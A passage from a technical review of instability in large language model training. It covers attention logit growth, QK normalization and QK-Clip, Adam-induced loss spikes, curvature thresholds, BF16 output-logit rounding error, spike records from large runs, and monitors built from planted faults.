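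This is a real prediction, which the entropy experiments didn't offer, but it rests on one new run. It uses results from smaller models to predict whether a planned model will be stable. That could keep a developer from starting an unstable run, but it doesn't warn of instability during a run. Wortsman and colleagues write that readings much before step 2,000 were uninformative and that, much later, the unstable runs had "long past diverged". They don't report how many steps passed between a reading above 10,000 and the rise in the loss.

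They also tested whether large logits alone impair training. In a model with 10 million parameters, they rescaled every query and key to keep the maximum logit near a chosen value. Learning deteriorated when that value was about 1,000. At 10,000, the model's loss was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can only predict each token from the one before it. Because the researchers set the logits themselves, this is good evidence that very large logits can impair training. It is less clear whether they do so in the same way when they grow gradually and the model has time to adapt.

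In another experiment, Wortsman and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that sets negative logits to zero, squares the positive ones and multiplies the result by a constant that depends on the length of the text. The attention weights no longer have to sum to one, so they can't saturate as they do in softmax. The logits still grew and training still became unstable, so entropy collapse can't be the root cause of logit growth, at least in these models. It looks more like one consequence of growing queries and keys.

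This seems to conflict with Hong and Lee's finding that training stays stable with ReLU kernel attention, which also has no exponential. The likely explanation is that their method divides each row by its total, which cancels any growth in the length of a query. Wortsman and colleagues' version doesn't divide the rows, so larger logits directly affect the layer's output. With softmax, entropy collapse could still make a failure worse once the logits have grown.

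### Different thresholds for different causes

Zhang and colleagues, at Oxford and Meta, studied whether bad data can make training diverge. They inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters without QK normalization. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps.

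Their main advance over earlier work was to run each setting with 20 random seeds, because runs with identical settings can end differently. In one example with 15 percent noise, two of four runs diverged. None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at the standard learning rate.

To compare divergence caused by high learning rates with divergence caused by noisy data, the researchers trained two groups of 540-million-parameter models. One group used clean text and learning rates between 0.0325 and 0.0525. The other used a learning rate of 0.0185 and text with 30 to 70 percent noise. The researchers chose these ranges so that the two groups would diverge at similar rates. At 30 percent noise no run diverged, and at 70 percent all 20 did.

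They compared the maximum attention logits at step 1,000. On clean text, settings with a maximum above roughly 4,000 had at least one divergence among their 20 seeds. On noisy text, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000, even at noise levels where every run failed. Both thresholds were about the same for dense models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters and for a mixture-of-experts model.

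Zhang and colleagues expected a lower threshold than Wortsman and colleagues' 10,000 because they measured earlier, in shorter runs with a shorter warmup. The threshold therefore depends on the training step at which an engineer takes the reading. These numbers also may not carry over to a different model.

The thresholds apply to settings, not to single runs. Every run that diverged was above the threshold for its group, but some runs above it remained stable. From a reading of 5,000 on clean text, an engineer could therefore conclude that the learning rate is risky, but not that this particular run will fail. A reading below the threshold doesn't guarantee stability either. If each run at a setting has a 1 percent chance of diverging, all 20 seeds will be stable about 82 percent of the time, and the setting will look safe.

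The timing also limits what the result shows. Zhang and colleagues chose step 1,000 because the earliest divergence happened then, so the reading gave no warning for that run. It did precede the later divergences, but the researchers don't report by how many steps, and they set the thresholds after seeing which runs had failed.

They propose using the maximum attention logit to diagnose why a run diverged. If it passed 1,800 but not 4,000 before the divergence, noisy data is the more likely cause, and if it passed 4,000, the learning rate is more likely. Diagnosis is a more modest use of the logits than early warning, and it is better supported because it only has to explain a failure that has already happened. Weight norms provide a second check, since they increased with the learning rate but not with the amount of noise.

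Training failed at a different maximum logit for each of the two causes, which suggests that the size of the largest logit alone does not determine when a run diverges. Yet QK normalization eliminated every divergence on noisy text, even at 70 percent noise. The growth of queries and keys therefore seems to be necessary for these failures, while the maximum logit is only a rough measure of how close a run is to one.

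### Bounding the logits

QK normalization divides each query and key by the root mean square of its *d* entries, which gives it a length of √d, and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Some versions also subtract the mean before dividing. If all the learned scales equal 1, the dot product of a query and a key is at most *d*, and dividing it by √d leaves a logit of at most √d, or about 11.3 when *d* is 128.

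Google researchers introduced QK normalization for large language and vision models after the attention logits of a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer grew out of control. With it, Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, thirty times the rate at which their 4.8-billion-parameter model had diverged without it. Logits can still grow, because training can raise the normalization's learned scales. The largest query–key product in *DriveZero*, 5,125, came from a model with QK normalization.

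Normalizing queries and keys also takes some extra computation. In *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) found that training was about 10 percent faster without the two normalizations in each layer. A bigger obstacle for some developers is multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values. A model with this design never reconstructs the full keys when it generates text, so they cannot be normalized.

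Logit soft-capping leaves the queries and keys alone and squeezes the logits just before softmax. With a cap *c*, it replaces each logit *z* with

- c · tanh(z / c)

Small logits hardly change, and no capped logit can exceed *c*. With a cap of 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9 and a logit of 100 becomes 48.2. The Kimi Team objects that the dot products can still grow excessively before the cap is applied. The gradient also shrinks as the dot products grow. At a logit of 100, it is 7 percent of what it would be without the cap, and at 500 it is practically zero, so training can do little to bring such a logit back down.

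The Kimi Team therefore developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights themselves. In ordinary multi-head attention, it works as follows:

1. During the forward pass, the program records the maximum logit S of each head.
2. The optimizer updates the weights as usual.
3. For each head where S exceeds a threshold τ, the program computes γ = τ/S.
4. It multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by √γ each, which multiplies all the head's logits by γ.

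If a head has a maximum logit of 400 and the threshold is 100, γ is 0.25, and QK-Clip halves both the query and key weights. The same inputs would then give a maximum of about 100. Heads below the threshold keep their weights. In latent attention, the heads share the part of the key that carries information about token positions. QK-Clip does not change that part and instead multiplies the matching part of each query by the full γ.

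The team had seen the maximum attention logit pass 1,000 within 15,000 steps in a trial run that used Muon to train a 53-billion-parameter model. They write that such levels usually lead to instability, with large loss spikes and occasional divergence, but they don't say whether this run failed.

The Kimi K2 team trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a QK-Clip threshold of 100 and had no loss spikes. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the attention heads (about 500 of 3,904) exceeded the threshold at least once. After that, none did. The smooth run is encouraging, but the team had no trillion-parameter run without QK-Clip to compare it with. They did make that comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model, where a stricter threshold of 30 had a negligible effect on the loss. This suggests that clipping does little harm.

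QK-Clip can lower accuracy with some optimizers. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) tested it with two optimizers in fine-tuning experiments. On a tool-use task, clipping raised accuracy from 69.1 to 73.2 percent with a version of Muon, but lowered it from 74.2 to 66.0 percent with the paper's own method.

Clipping can also shrink key weights too much when several query heads share a key head. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model with five query heads per key head. In early experiments, splitting the correction equally between query and key weights made the shared keys shrink faster than training could restore them, and they drifted toward zero. The developers reasoned that the gradients from the different query heads partly cancel at the shared key, which slows its recovery. They therefore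 gave the key a smaller part of the correction, scaling its weights by γʳ and the query weights by γ¹⁻ʳ, where r = 1/(1 + √G) for *G* query heads per key head. For five query heads, *r* is about 0.31, so a γ of 0.25 shrinks the key weights to 65 percent of their size and the query weights to 38 percent.

### When clipping is not enough

Anson and Aitchison tested QK-Clip, with the Kimi Team's thresholds of 30 and 100, in models of about one billion parameters trained with Muon for 5,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.003, QK-Clip gave worse results than their own method, especially with latent attention. At 0.03, QK normalization prevented instability but QK-Clip did not. *Musec* (2026) found milder instability in a medium-sized model at a high learning rate. Muon with QK-Clip did better than Muon alone, but its validation loss oscillated throughout training.

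Anson and Aitchison think that the important quantity is how fast the logits change. If an update changes a query by Δq and a key by Δk, their dot product changes by approximately

- q · Δk + Δq · k

The longer the query, the more a change to the key affects the attention logit, and vice versa. The QuacK method therefore lowers the learning rate of a head's query weights as its key weights grow, and does the same for the key weights as the query weights grow. Training with QuacK remained stable at the learning rate where QK-Clip failed, and the maximum logit stayed under control without being capped.

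Somasundaram and colleagues showed that the change in a row's logits limits how much attention weight an update can move. If the largest and smallest changes in the row differ by *r*, the update can move at most a fraction tanh(r/4) of the attention weight from some tokens to others, whatever the logits were before. The limit is 24 percent for r = 1 and 76 percent for r = 4. A cap on the logits' size still allows large changes as long as the logits stay under the cap, and a high learning rate makes such changes more likely.

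The evidence against QK-Clip is still limited. Anson and Aitchison used one architecture and one dataset, and their runs were far shorter than Kimi K2's 15.5-trillion-token run. A learning rate at which clipping fails in a small test may also be one that no developer would choose for a large run. But their results do show that limiting the maximum logit with a threshold does not guarantee stable attention.

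### Reading logits from a fused kernel

Huang and colleagues considered logit monitoring impractical in large runs because of how FlashAttention works. Anson and Aitchison similarly object that QK-Clip needs custom attention code to be efficient.

Motif Technologies found a low-overhead solution in how the FlashAttention kernel computes softmax. The exponential of a large logit can exceed the largest number the processor can represent, so the kernel subtracts the row's maximum from every logit before exponentiating. Because it processes only one block of the table at a time, it keeps a running maximum for each row and updates it as new blocks arrive. The maxima an engineer needs are therefore already on the chip.

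Motif Technologies extended the forward kernel of FlashAttention-4 to reduce these row maxima to one number per head and output it. The program then passes the largest value across all processors to the optimizer. The company did this every 10 steps, with a clipping threshold of 100 in the main part of pretraining and 200 when training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The report calls the added work negligible but gives no timings.

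This largely resolves the objection about runtime overhead. Modifying the kernel is still difficult for a team that relies on a standard library, but it only has to be done once, and Motif Technologies has released reference code. Attention entropy is a little harder to compute this way because the kernel would need another running total for each row, the sum of the logits weighted by their exponentials.

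### A capped gauge

The best-known remedies for logit growth also make the maximum logit less useful as a warning. In Kimi K2, the maximum logit rose quickly to its cap of 100, stayed there, and began to fall only after about 30 percent of training. While it was at the cap, an engineer could not have distinguished a head whose logits would otherwise have settled at 110 from one whose logits would have grown to 10,000.

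With QK-Clip, the corrections retain some of the information that clipping removes from the maximum logit. An engineer can log γ for each head and the share of heads clipped. If a head's γ is 0.9 at every check, its logits are growing by about 11 percent between checks. Neither the Kimi Team nor Motif Technologies reports using these numbers as an alarm. Once clipping stops, as it did in Kimi K2 after step 70,000, the maximum logit becomes informative again because a new rise toward the threshold would be visible.

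Soft-capping hides growth in the logits after the cap, but the growth remains visible in the values before it, which are unbounded. QK normalization removes more of the signal because the lengths of the raw queries and keys no longer affect the logits, and only the learned scales can still push them up. Those scales are worth logging. In the run by Donaghy and colleagues, the steady growth of one such scale was a sign of the fault in their attention code.

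Training can also fail elsewhere in the network while attention logits stay bounded. Wortsman and colleagues found such a failure in small models with QK normalization and no weight decay. At high learning rates, the output logits, which the model uses to predict the next token, became extremely negative toward the end of training, and the loss diverged. A separate penalty on the output logits fixed this.

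## Loss spikes, curvature and gradient norms

Training can fail even when the attention logits stay bounded. The optimizer's steps may be too large for the curvature of the loss, or values in the model's final layer may become too large for their number format. Either problem can make the loss spike. Researchers have looked for warnings in the curvature, Adam's running averages and the gradient norm.

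### When a step overshoots

The simplest example has a single weight θ and the loss 5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. The gradient is 10θ, and the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, is 10. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from θ. The table shows how θ changes when it starts at 1.

| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
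|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 2.59 |

At a learning rate of 0.15, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. At 0.21, each step lands farther away, and after ten steps the loss is 6.7 times its starting value. In general, with learning rate η and curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows when λ exceeds 2/η.

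A network's curvature differs by direction. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, so it is the first to cross the threshold, which it also passed when Zhai and colleagues cut the attention temperature. Training doesn't always diverge after this crossing, because curvature also changes as the weights move. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which has a curved valley of minima. At a learning rate of 0.95, the threshold is 2.11. When the weights start in a steep part of the valley, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then recovers fully as the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01.

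Healthy training also tends to bring sharpness up to the threshold of 2/η. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharpness under a constant learning rate usually rises until it reaches the threshold, then oscillates around it while the loss keeps falling. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. When the learning rate changes, sharpness follows the threshold, falling during warmup and rising as the learning rate decays. An alarm set at the threshold would therefore go off in many healthy runs.

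### Adam's threshold

Adam divides each weight's update by √v, so its stability depends on the curvature divided by the same factor. The largest value of this rescaled curvature is called the preconditioned sharpness.

Adam's other running average, *m*, raises the threshold. When steps overshoot, the gradient changes sign every time. With β₁ = 0.9, gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in the average, which settles at 1/19 of their size. The curvature can therefore be 19 times larger before the steps diverge:

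- threshold = (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38/η

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) tested this on a small image classifier with eight adaptive optimizers, using the whole training set at every step. In each case, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising in the meantime. Comparing ordinary sharpness with 38/η would therefore mislead an engineer who trains with Adam.

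### How a stale average produces a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that Adam can produce loss spikes even when the curvature never changes. They minimized θ²/2, whose curvature is always 1, with learning rates far below 2. Plain gradient descent converges smoothly at these rates, but with Adam the loss fell steadily and then shot up.

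As θ approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks and *v* shrinks with it. Adam divides by √v, so its effective learning rate, η/√v, keeps growing. The spikes began when this effective rate reached about 38, whatever the value of η.

At that point the gradient starts to grow again, but *v* mostly reflects older gradients, so it doesn't immediately grow and shorten the steps. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the rescaled curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, and *v* kept falling until step 845 even though the gradient was rising. √v fell by about half a percent per step, which over 63 steps would put the rescaled curvature about 37 percent above the threshold. The gradient then became large enough to increase *v*, and the loss recovered. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, *v* tracked the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated.

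Engineers can check whether the running average *v* is stale with almost no extra computation. For each weight matrix, they divide the current squared gradients by *v*, average the results and take the square root. This value is near 1 when *v* is up to date and far above 1 when *v* lags behind a rise in the gradient. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested this on models that match images with captions. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in the value, a sequence that would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

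The jump in the ratio predicted loss spikes only when it occurred in the layer that first processes the image patches, so logging the ratio only for the other transformer layers would have given no useful warning. The count of 28 comes from checking whether a jump preceded each loss spike, so it doesn't show what share of jumps were false alarms.

Eight steps are too few for an engineer to react, but a program can use the ratio immediately. In the same experiments, the researchers divided each matrix's learning rate by the ratio whenever it exceeded 1. This removed the instability and gave better accuracy than clipping the gradient.

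### Predicting spikes from curvature

Bai and colleagues also looked for a statistic that would tell harmless threshold crossings from those that lead to spikes. For a step of gradient descent with gradient *g* and Hessian *H*, the loss changes by approximately

- −η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

The first term is the expected decrease in loss and the second is the increase due to curvature. The loss rises when their total is positive, which happens when gᵀHg/‖g‖² exceeds 2/η. This ratio is the curvature in the direction of the gradient, which can be much lower than the highest curvature in any direction. For Adam, the researchers used the rescaled curvature and divided it by 19 to account for momentum, so the threshold remained 2/η.

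In a two-layer network trained with Adam, the largest curvature exceeded the threshold ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times. The directional curvature exceeded the threshold only when a spike occurred, so it was the more accurate statistic. However, it gave less warning in another small network, where it crossed the threshold at step 184, just as the spike began. The largest curvature had crossed at step 179.

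They then trained an eight-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, *v* for the embedding and value matrices shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, as it would if new gradients contributed almost nothing. Random variation between batches made the directional curvature noisy, so they took the minimum of its values at the previous, current and next steps. This minimum exceeded the threshold at all seven spikes and at no other time.

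The match is impressive, but it isn't a forecast, because the statistic includes the next step's value and a live monitor could compute it only one step late. The match also rests on only seven spikes from one small model.

The evidence that the slow average helps cause the spikes is stronger, because the researchers changed how slowly it updates. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 suppressed the spikes in the small transformer. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lower values of β₂ consistently gave fewer spikes. However, many developers of large models already use a β₂ of 0.95 or less and still see spikes. Bai and colleagues think that the shape of the loss and Adam's averages probably act together in large runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes it as an open question whether the spikes in those runs are mainly threshold crossings.

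Measuring curvature also takes a lot of computation. Computing the directional curvature requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which means differentiating through the network twice. Bai and colleagues found this demanding for models much beyond 200 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues add that fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention usually lack code for second derivatives, and that finding the largest curvature can take hundreds of iterations.

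They propose a cheaper measure, critical sharpness, which needs only forward passes:

1. The program takes the update that the optimizer is about to make and tries it at different learning rates, doubling or halving the rate until it has one that lowers the loss and one that raises it.
2. It repeatedly halves the gap between the two rates to find the critical rate, where the loss starts to rise.
3. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate.

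Computing critical sharpness usually takes five or six forward passes. Kalra and colleagues applied it to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that sharpness rose during training in these models too. Critical sharpness could make curvature practical to log in large runs, but like sharpness itself, it gives little warning. A value above 2/η means that the next step will raise the loss on the examples tested. In their smaller language models, critical sharpness oscillated just below this threshold for most of training, so a monitor would have little room to distinguish normal values from dangerous ones.

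### Output logits and rounding error

A different instability develops in the final layer, which computes an output logit for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the model's last hidden vector and that token's learned vector. Softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities. In Wortsman and colleagues' small models, these logits became extremely negative.

Their remedy, z-loss, came from the developers of Google's PaLM model. If *Z* is the sum of the exponentials of all the output logits, z-loss adds this penalty to the training loss:

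- 0.0001 × (log *Z*)²

Adding the same number to every logit shifts log *Z* but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not prevent such a shift. Z-loss pulls the logits back with a penalty that is 0.01 when log *Z* is 10 and 1 when log *Z* is −100.

Adam is a likely cause of the drift. The gradients for the vocabulary vectors always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the vectors' average. Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, which is much smaller for rare tokens than for common ones, so the updates no longer cancel and the average moves.

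This movement would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues explain why it does damage in BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training. BF16 numbers are spaced about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. For example, if two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, their probabilities are 27 and 73 percent. If both logits drift down by 1,025, they round to the same number, and both tokens get a probability of 50 percent.

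To measure this error, the researchers recomputed the output logits in 32-bit precision from the same hidden vectors and took the root mean square of the differences. They then trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, with five random seeds per setting. At a learning rate of 0.1, every model with a 16-bit final layer eventually failed, and none with a 32-bit final layer did. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

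The output logits also grew in the 32-bit models, without harm, so an alarm based on their size would have gone off in runs that stayed stable. The rounding error did separate the stable runs from the failed ones. Because it also contributes to the failures, it is one of the better candidates for early warning. However, Chen and colleagues did not set a fixed alarm threshold for it, and they used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures.

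Three remedies kept the error low and prevented the late failures in these tests: z-loss, subtracting the average vocabulary vector after every step, and using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam in the final layer.

### Bad tokens and bad batches

Chen and colleagues tested whether the text a model was training on at the time caused fast loss spikes, which they produced in a 162-million-parameter model with a high learning rate. A few tokens accounted for most of each spike. When the researchers left out the tokens with abnormally high losses, as few as 0.2 percent of the total, the visible spikes disappeared. But the model then learned more slowly, so the underlying problem remained even though the loss curve was smoother.

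They also tried skipping whole batches, but this only postponed the spikes. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above normal, the program discarded the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state.

The worst prediction came on ordinary text. The text ended with "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model instead gave a very large logit to "ible", and its loss on that token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instability lies in the weights and the optimizer's averages, and that particular texts only expose it.

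Their fast spikes also depended heavily on the architecture. Adding learned scales to the normalization layers greatly reduced them in all five matched pairs of runs. Many current models have such scales, so these results may not apply directly to large runs.

Other evidence suggests that loss spikes depend on the state of the model. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) compares runs that read the same data in the same order but start from different weights. Ordinary fluctuations in the loss match across runs, but spikes can occur at different steps.

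### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

Most of these experiments used small models or deliberately unstable settings. *K2-Horizon* has the best record from large production runs. It counts every spike in all of the project's pretraining runs, including those that never produced a finished model.

The K2 Team used a detector from its earlier *K2-V2* report. At each step, the detector takes the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1 percent of the run. It also takes the typical distance of the losses from that median. The score is

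- *z* = (loss − median loss) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. Medians are useful here because a few extreme losses barely affect them. A spike begins when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a score of about 15. At that scale, a rise of about 0.06 would have counted as a spike. The detector uses only the loss, so it could not have detected the temporary drop in the 3.7-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores.

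Each rollback abandons some training steps and replaces them with new ones. The K2 Team therefore counted spikes separately on the kept branch, which led to the final model, and on the erased branches. The 375-billion-parameter model has two rows because the team changed the training data after 210,000 steps and restarted the optimizer's averages.

| Run | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes erased | Rollbacks |
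|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

In the first phase of the largest run, 69 percent of the spikes were on erased branches. Testing an alarm only on the finished model's loss curve would therefore miss most of the events it was meant to catch. However, the erased count is somewhat inflated because a spike that recurs after each restart counts every time.

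Most of the spikes that were not erased by a rollback were short, and half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. In a far worse spike that was erased, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. After a rollback of about 2,500 steps, training passed the same point without trouble.

The 3.7-billion-parameter and 36-billion-parameter models were trained on identical batches at every step with the same peak learning rate, but the smaller model's loss spiked 226 times and the larger model's 33 times. The batches alone therefore did not determine how often the loss spiked. The two architectures differ in many ways, so this comparison can't identify which difference mattered.

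The learning-rate schedule may also affect when spikes occur. In the 0.9-billion model, whose learning rate decayed throughout, 91 percent of the spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. In the other runs, which held the learning rate at its peak, the share was between 43 and 67 percent. The K2 Team suspects that the long period at a high learning rate explains the late spikes. This fits a stability threshold that rises as the learning rate falls, although sharpness tends to rise with the threshold.

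### The gradient norm gives almost no warning

The gradient norm would be the most convenient warning statistic because training programs already compute it. *Spike No More* (2023) found some connection between the norm and spikes when it compared several ways of setting up a model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens. Only the methods that kept a theoretical upper bound on the gradient norm small avoided spikes. In the other runs, the gradient norm and the loss both spiked, but this doesn't show whether the norm rose early enough to be useful as a warning.

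The K2 Team tested this directly in the 375-billion-parameter run. They modelled the probability that a spike would begin at each step, given the gradient norm over the preceding steps. Because spikes may cluster or follow restarts, they also controlled for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. A higher norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect in either phase. The K2 Team doesn't regard even the ten-step rise as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

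The signal is also weak in practice. Phase 1 had 267 spikes across all branches in at least 210,000 steps, or at most one spike per 790 steps. If the gradient norm were three standard deviations above normal, the odds of a spike at the next step would be about seven times as high, but the chance would still be less than 1 percent. An engineer who stopped the run at every such reading would nearly always stop it unnecessarily.

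This is the most informative negative result on early warnings, because it comes from a real run with hundreds of spikes and includes the erased branches. But it concerns a single number for the whole network, in which a warning from one layer, like the stale average in the image models, could disappear. Bai and colleagues found that gradients in some layers became unusually small before a spike, which an alarm for high gradient norms would miss.

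Other statistics, including the loss itself, can also give early warning. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), one program generated the model's answers and another computed its updates. After the researchers introduced a distortion, the gap between the two programs' token probabilities became noticeable while the gradient norm still looked normal. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026), alarms computed from the loss history preceded all 23 spikes of a small transformer.

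### A spike already present in the checkpoint

In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the five repeat spikes after training resumed from step 199,500 all began between steps 199,538 and 199,542. This consistency suggests that there was something to detect before the spikes began.

After the rollback to step 196,000, the run reached the same steps by a slightly different path and got past them. Four later resumes at step 199,500 did the same. Resumed runs normally reread the same data, so the difference was probably in the weights and optimizer averages. The old checkpoint was already unstable in a way that the next few dozen batches would nearly always expose.

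The K2 Team deliberately lets its monitor restart training from the same checkpoint repeatedly, because repeated failures at one step show engineers that the checkpoint is suspect. They can then decide how far to roll back, but only after the spike has occurred several times. The faulty state existed at least 38 steps before the loss rose, within the range where the gradient norm carried no measurable signal. A statistic that revealed that state in the checkpoint would leave enough time for an automatic rollback.

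## Monitors built from a known fault

A checkpoint can contain a fault that neither the loss nor the gradient norm shows. One way to find a statistic that does show it is to start from a known fault and work out what trace it must leave. Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a three-step principle:

1. Find the part of the training state where the fault first leaves a lasting change.
2. Derive the structure of that change from the way the fault works.
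3. Measure the change in terms of what the affected part of the network computes.

They applied the principle to a rounding fault in attention and to the routers of mixture-of-experts models.

### The trace of a biased rounding error

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traces the rounding fault to a number that FlashAttention computes for each token in each head during the backward pass. FlashAttention multiplies each entry of the attention output by the gradient for that entry and adds up the products. In low precision the sum is slightly wrong, and the errors are biased, so they don't average out to zero. Each error enters the update of the query weights multiplied by a matrix that depends on the token's input vector and the keys it attends to. These matrices are similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors accumulate in a few directions.

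Huang and colleagues derive how fast this happens. Over *n* errors, the biased part of the total grows in proportion to *n*, while the random part grows only with √*n*. If the bias is one-hundredth the size of the random errors, the biased part equals the random part after 10,000 errors and is ten times as large after a million.

The trace ends up in the query and key weights, but the random values that the weights started with can hide it. The researchers therefore subtract the weights of 500 steps earlier, which leaves only the recent changes. If the fault has pushed these changes into a few directions, a few singular values should dominate. Two measures capture this:

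- stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)
- effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of singular value *i* in the sum of squares

For a matrix with 100 equal singular values, both measures are 100. If one value doubles, the stable rank drops to about 26 and the effective rank only to about 98. Stable rank is very sensitive to a single dominant direction, while effective rank also depends on how evenly the remaining weight is spread across the other directions.

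### From weights to the query–key product

The attention logits depend on the query and key weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If training doubled the query weights and halved the key weights, both matrices would change a lot and every logit would stay the same. Huang and colleagues therefore also measure how the product changes over the 500 steps:

- change in the product = ΔW_Q W_Kᵀ + W_Q ΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_Q ΔW_Kᵀ

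The first two terms form the first-order part, in which one matrix changes while the other keeps its old value. The last term is usually much smaller, because the weights change little within 500 steps.

This monitor needs only a copy of the earlier weights, not a modified attention kernel. For a single head, the change in the product has a rank of at most twice the head's dimension, so a program can compute its singular values from a much smaller matrix. In a timing test at size 4,000, this reduced the time from 3.6 seconds to 0.12.

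### The planted fault

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. They introduced the fault by cutting off binary digits from the attention output and the gradient arriving at it during attention's backward pass. The most severe version kept no binary digits after the first, so 1.9 became 1. Milder versions kept one more digit, which turns 1.9 into 1.5, or two more, which gives 1.75.

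The table compares the run with the severe fault to a healthy run at step 15,000, about 4,000 steps before the loss started to rise.

| Statistic | Percentage of the healthy run's value |
|---|---|
| Stable rank of recent updates | 51 |
| Effective rank of recent updates | 87 |
| Size of recent updates | 104 |
| Stable rank of the weights | 96 |
| Effective rank of the weights | 97 |

The weights and the size of the updates looked almost normal, so an engineer who logged only norms would have had little reason to worry.

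The query–key product showed the severe fault about as clearly as the weight updates did, but it was more useful with the milder faults. At step 35,000 of the run that kept one digit, the effective rank was 16.6 percent below the healthy run's for the query and key updates and 25.8 percent below for the first-order part. That run's loss began to rise near step 36,000. With the mildest fault, the two deficits were 3.5 and 9.9 percent. Huang and colleagues report no rise in loss for this fault, so a deficit of 10 percent might never lead to a failure.

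These percentages depend on a healthy twin, a run with the same settings and no fault. The researchers stress that healthy updates can also have low rank and that their rank changes during training. In the healthy run, it first grew and then levelled off. Training a twin of a very large model would double the cost. An engineer could instead look for a lasting fall in the run's own effective rank, but Huang and colleagues did not set or test a threshold for this. They also don't give the step at which the deviation first became distinguishable, so 4,000 steps is the lead time of one reading in one run with a deliberately severe fault.

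### Router entropy

The second monitor concerns how a router selects experts for each token. The router stores one weight vector per expert. It takes the dot product of the token's vector with each expert's vector and turns these scores into probabilities with softmax. The token then goes to the experts with the highest probabilities, 6 of 128 in the test model. Routers usually hold less than 0.1 percent of a model's weights, but they determine which of the other weights a token uses.

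Some developers track the similarity of the experts' weight vectors, since similar vectors suggest that the experts are becoming redundant. This measure can mislead because training can make the vectors more similar without changing the probabilities. For example, if training adds the same vector to every expert's weights, all of a token's scores shift by the same amount. Among finished models, Huang and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although both spread their probabilities equally widely.

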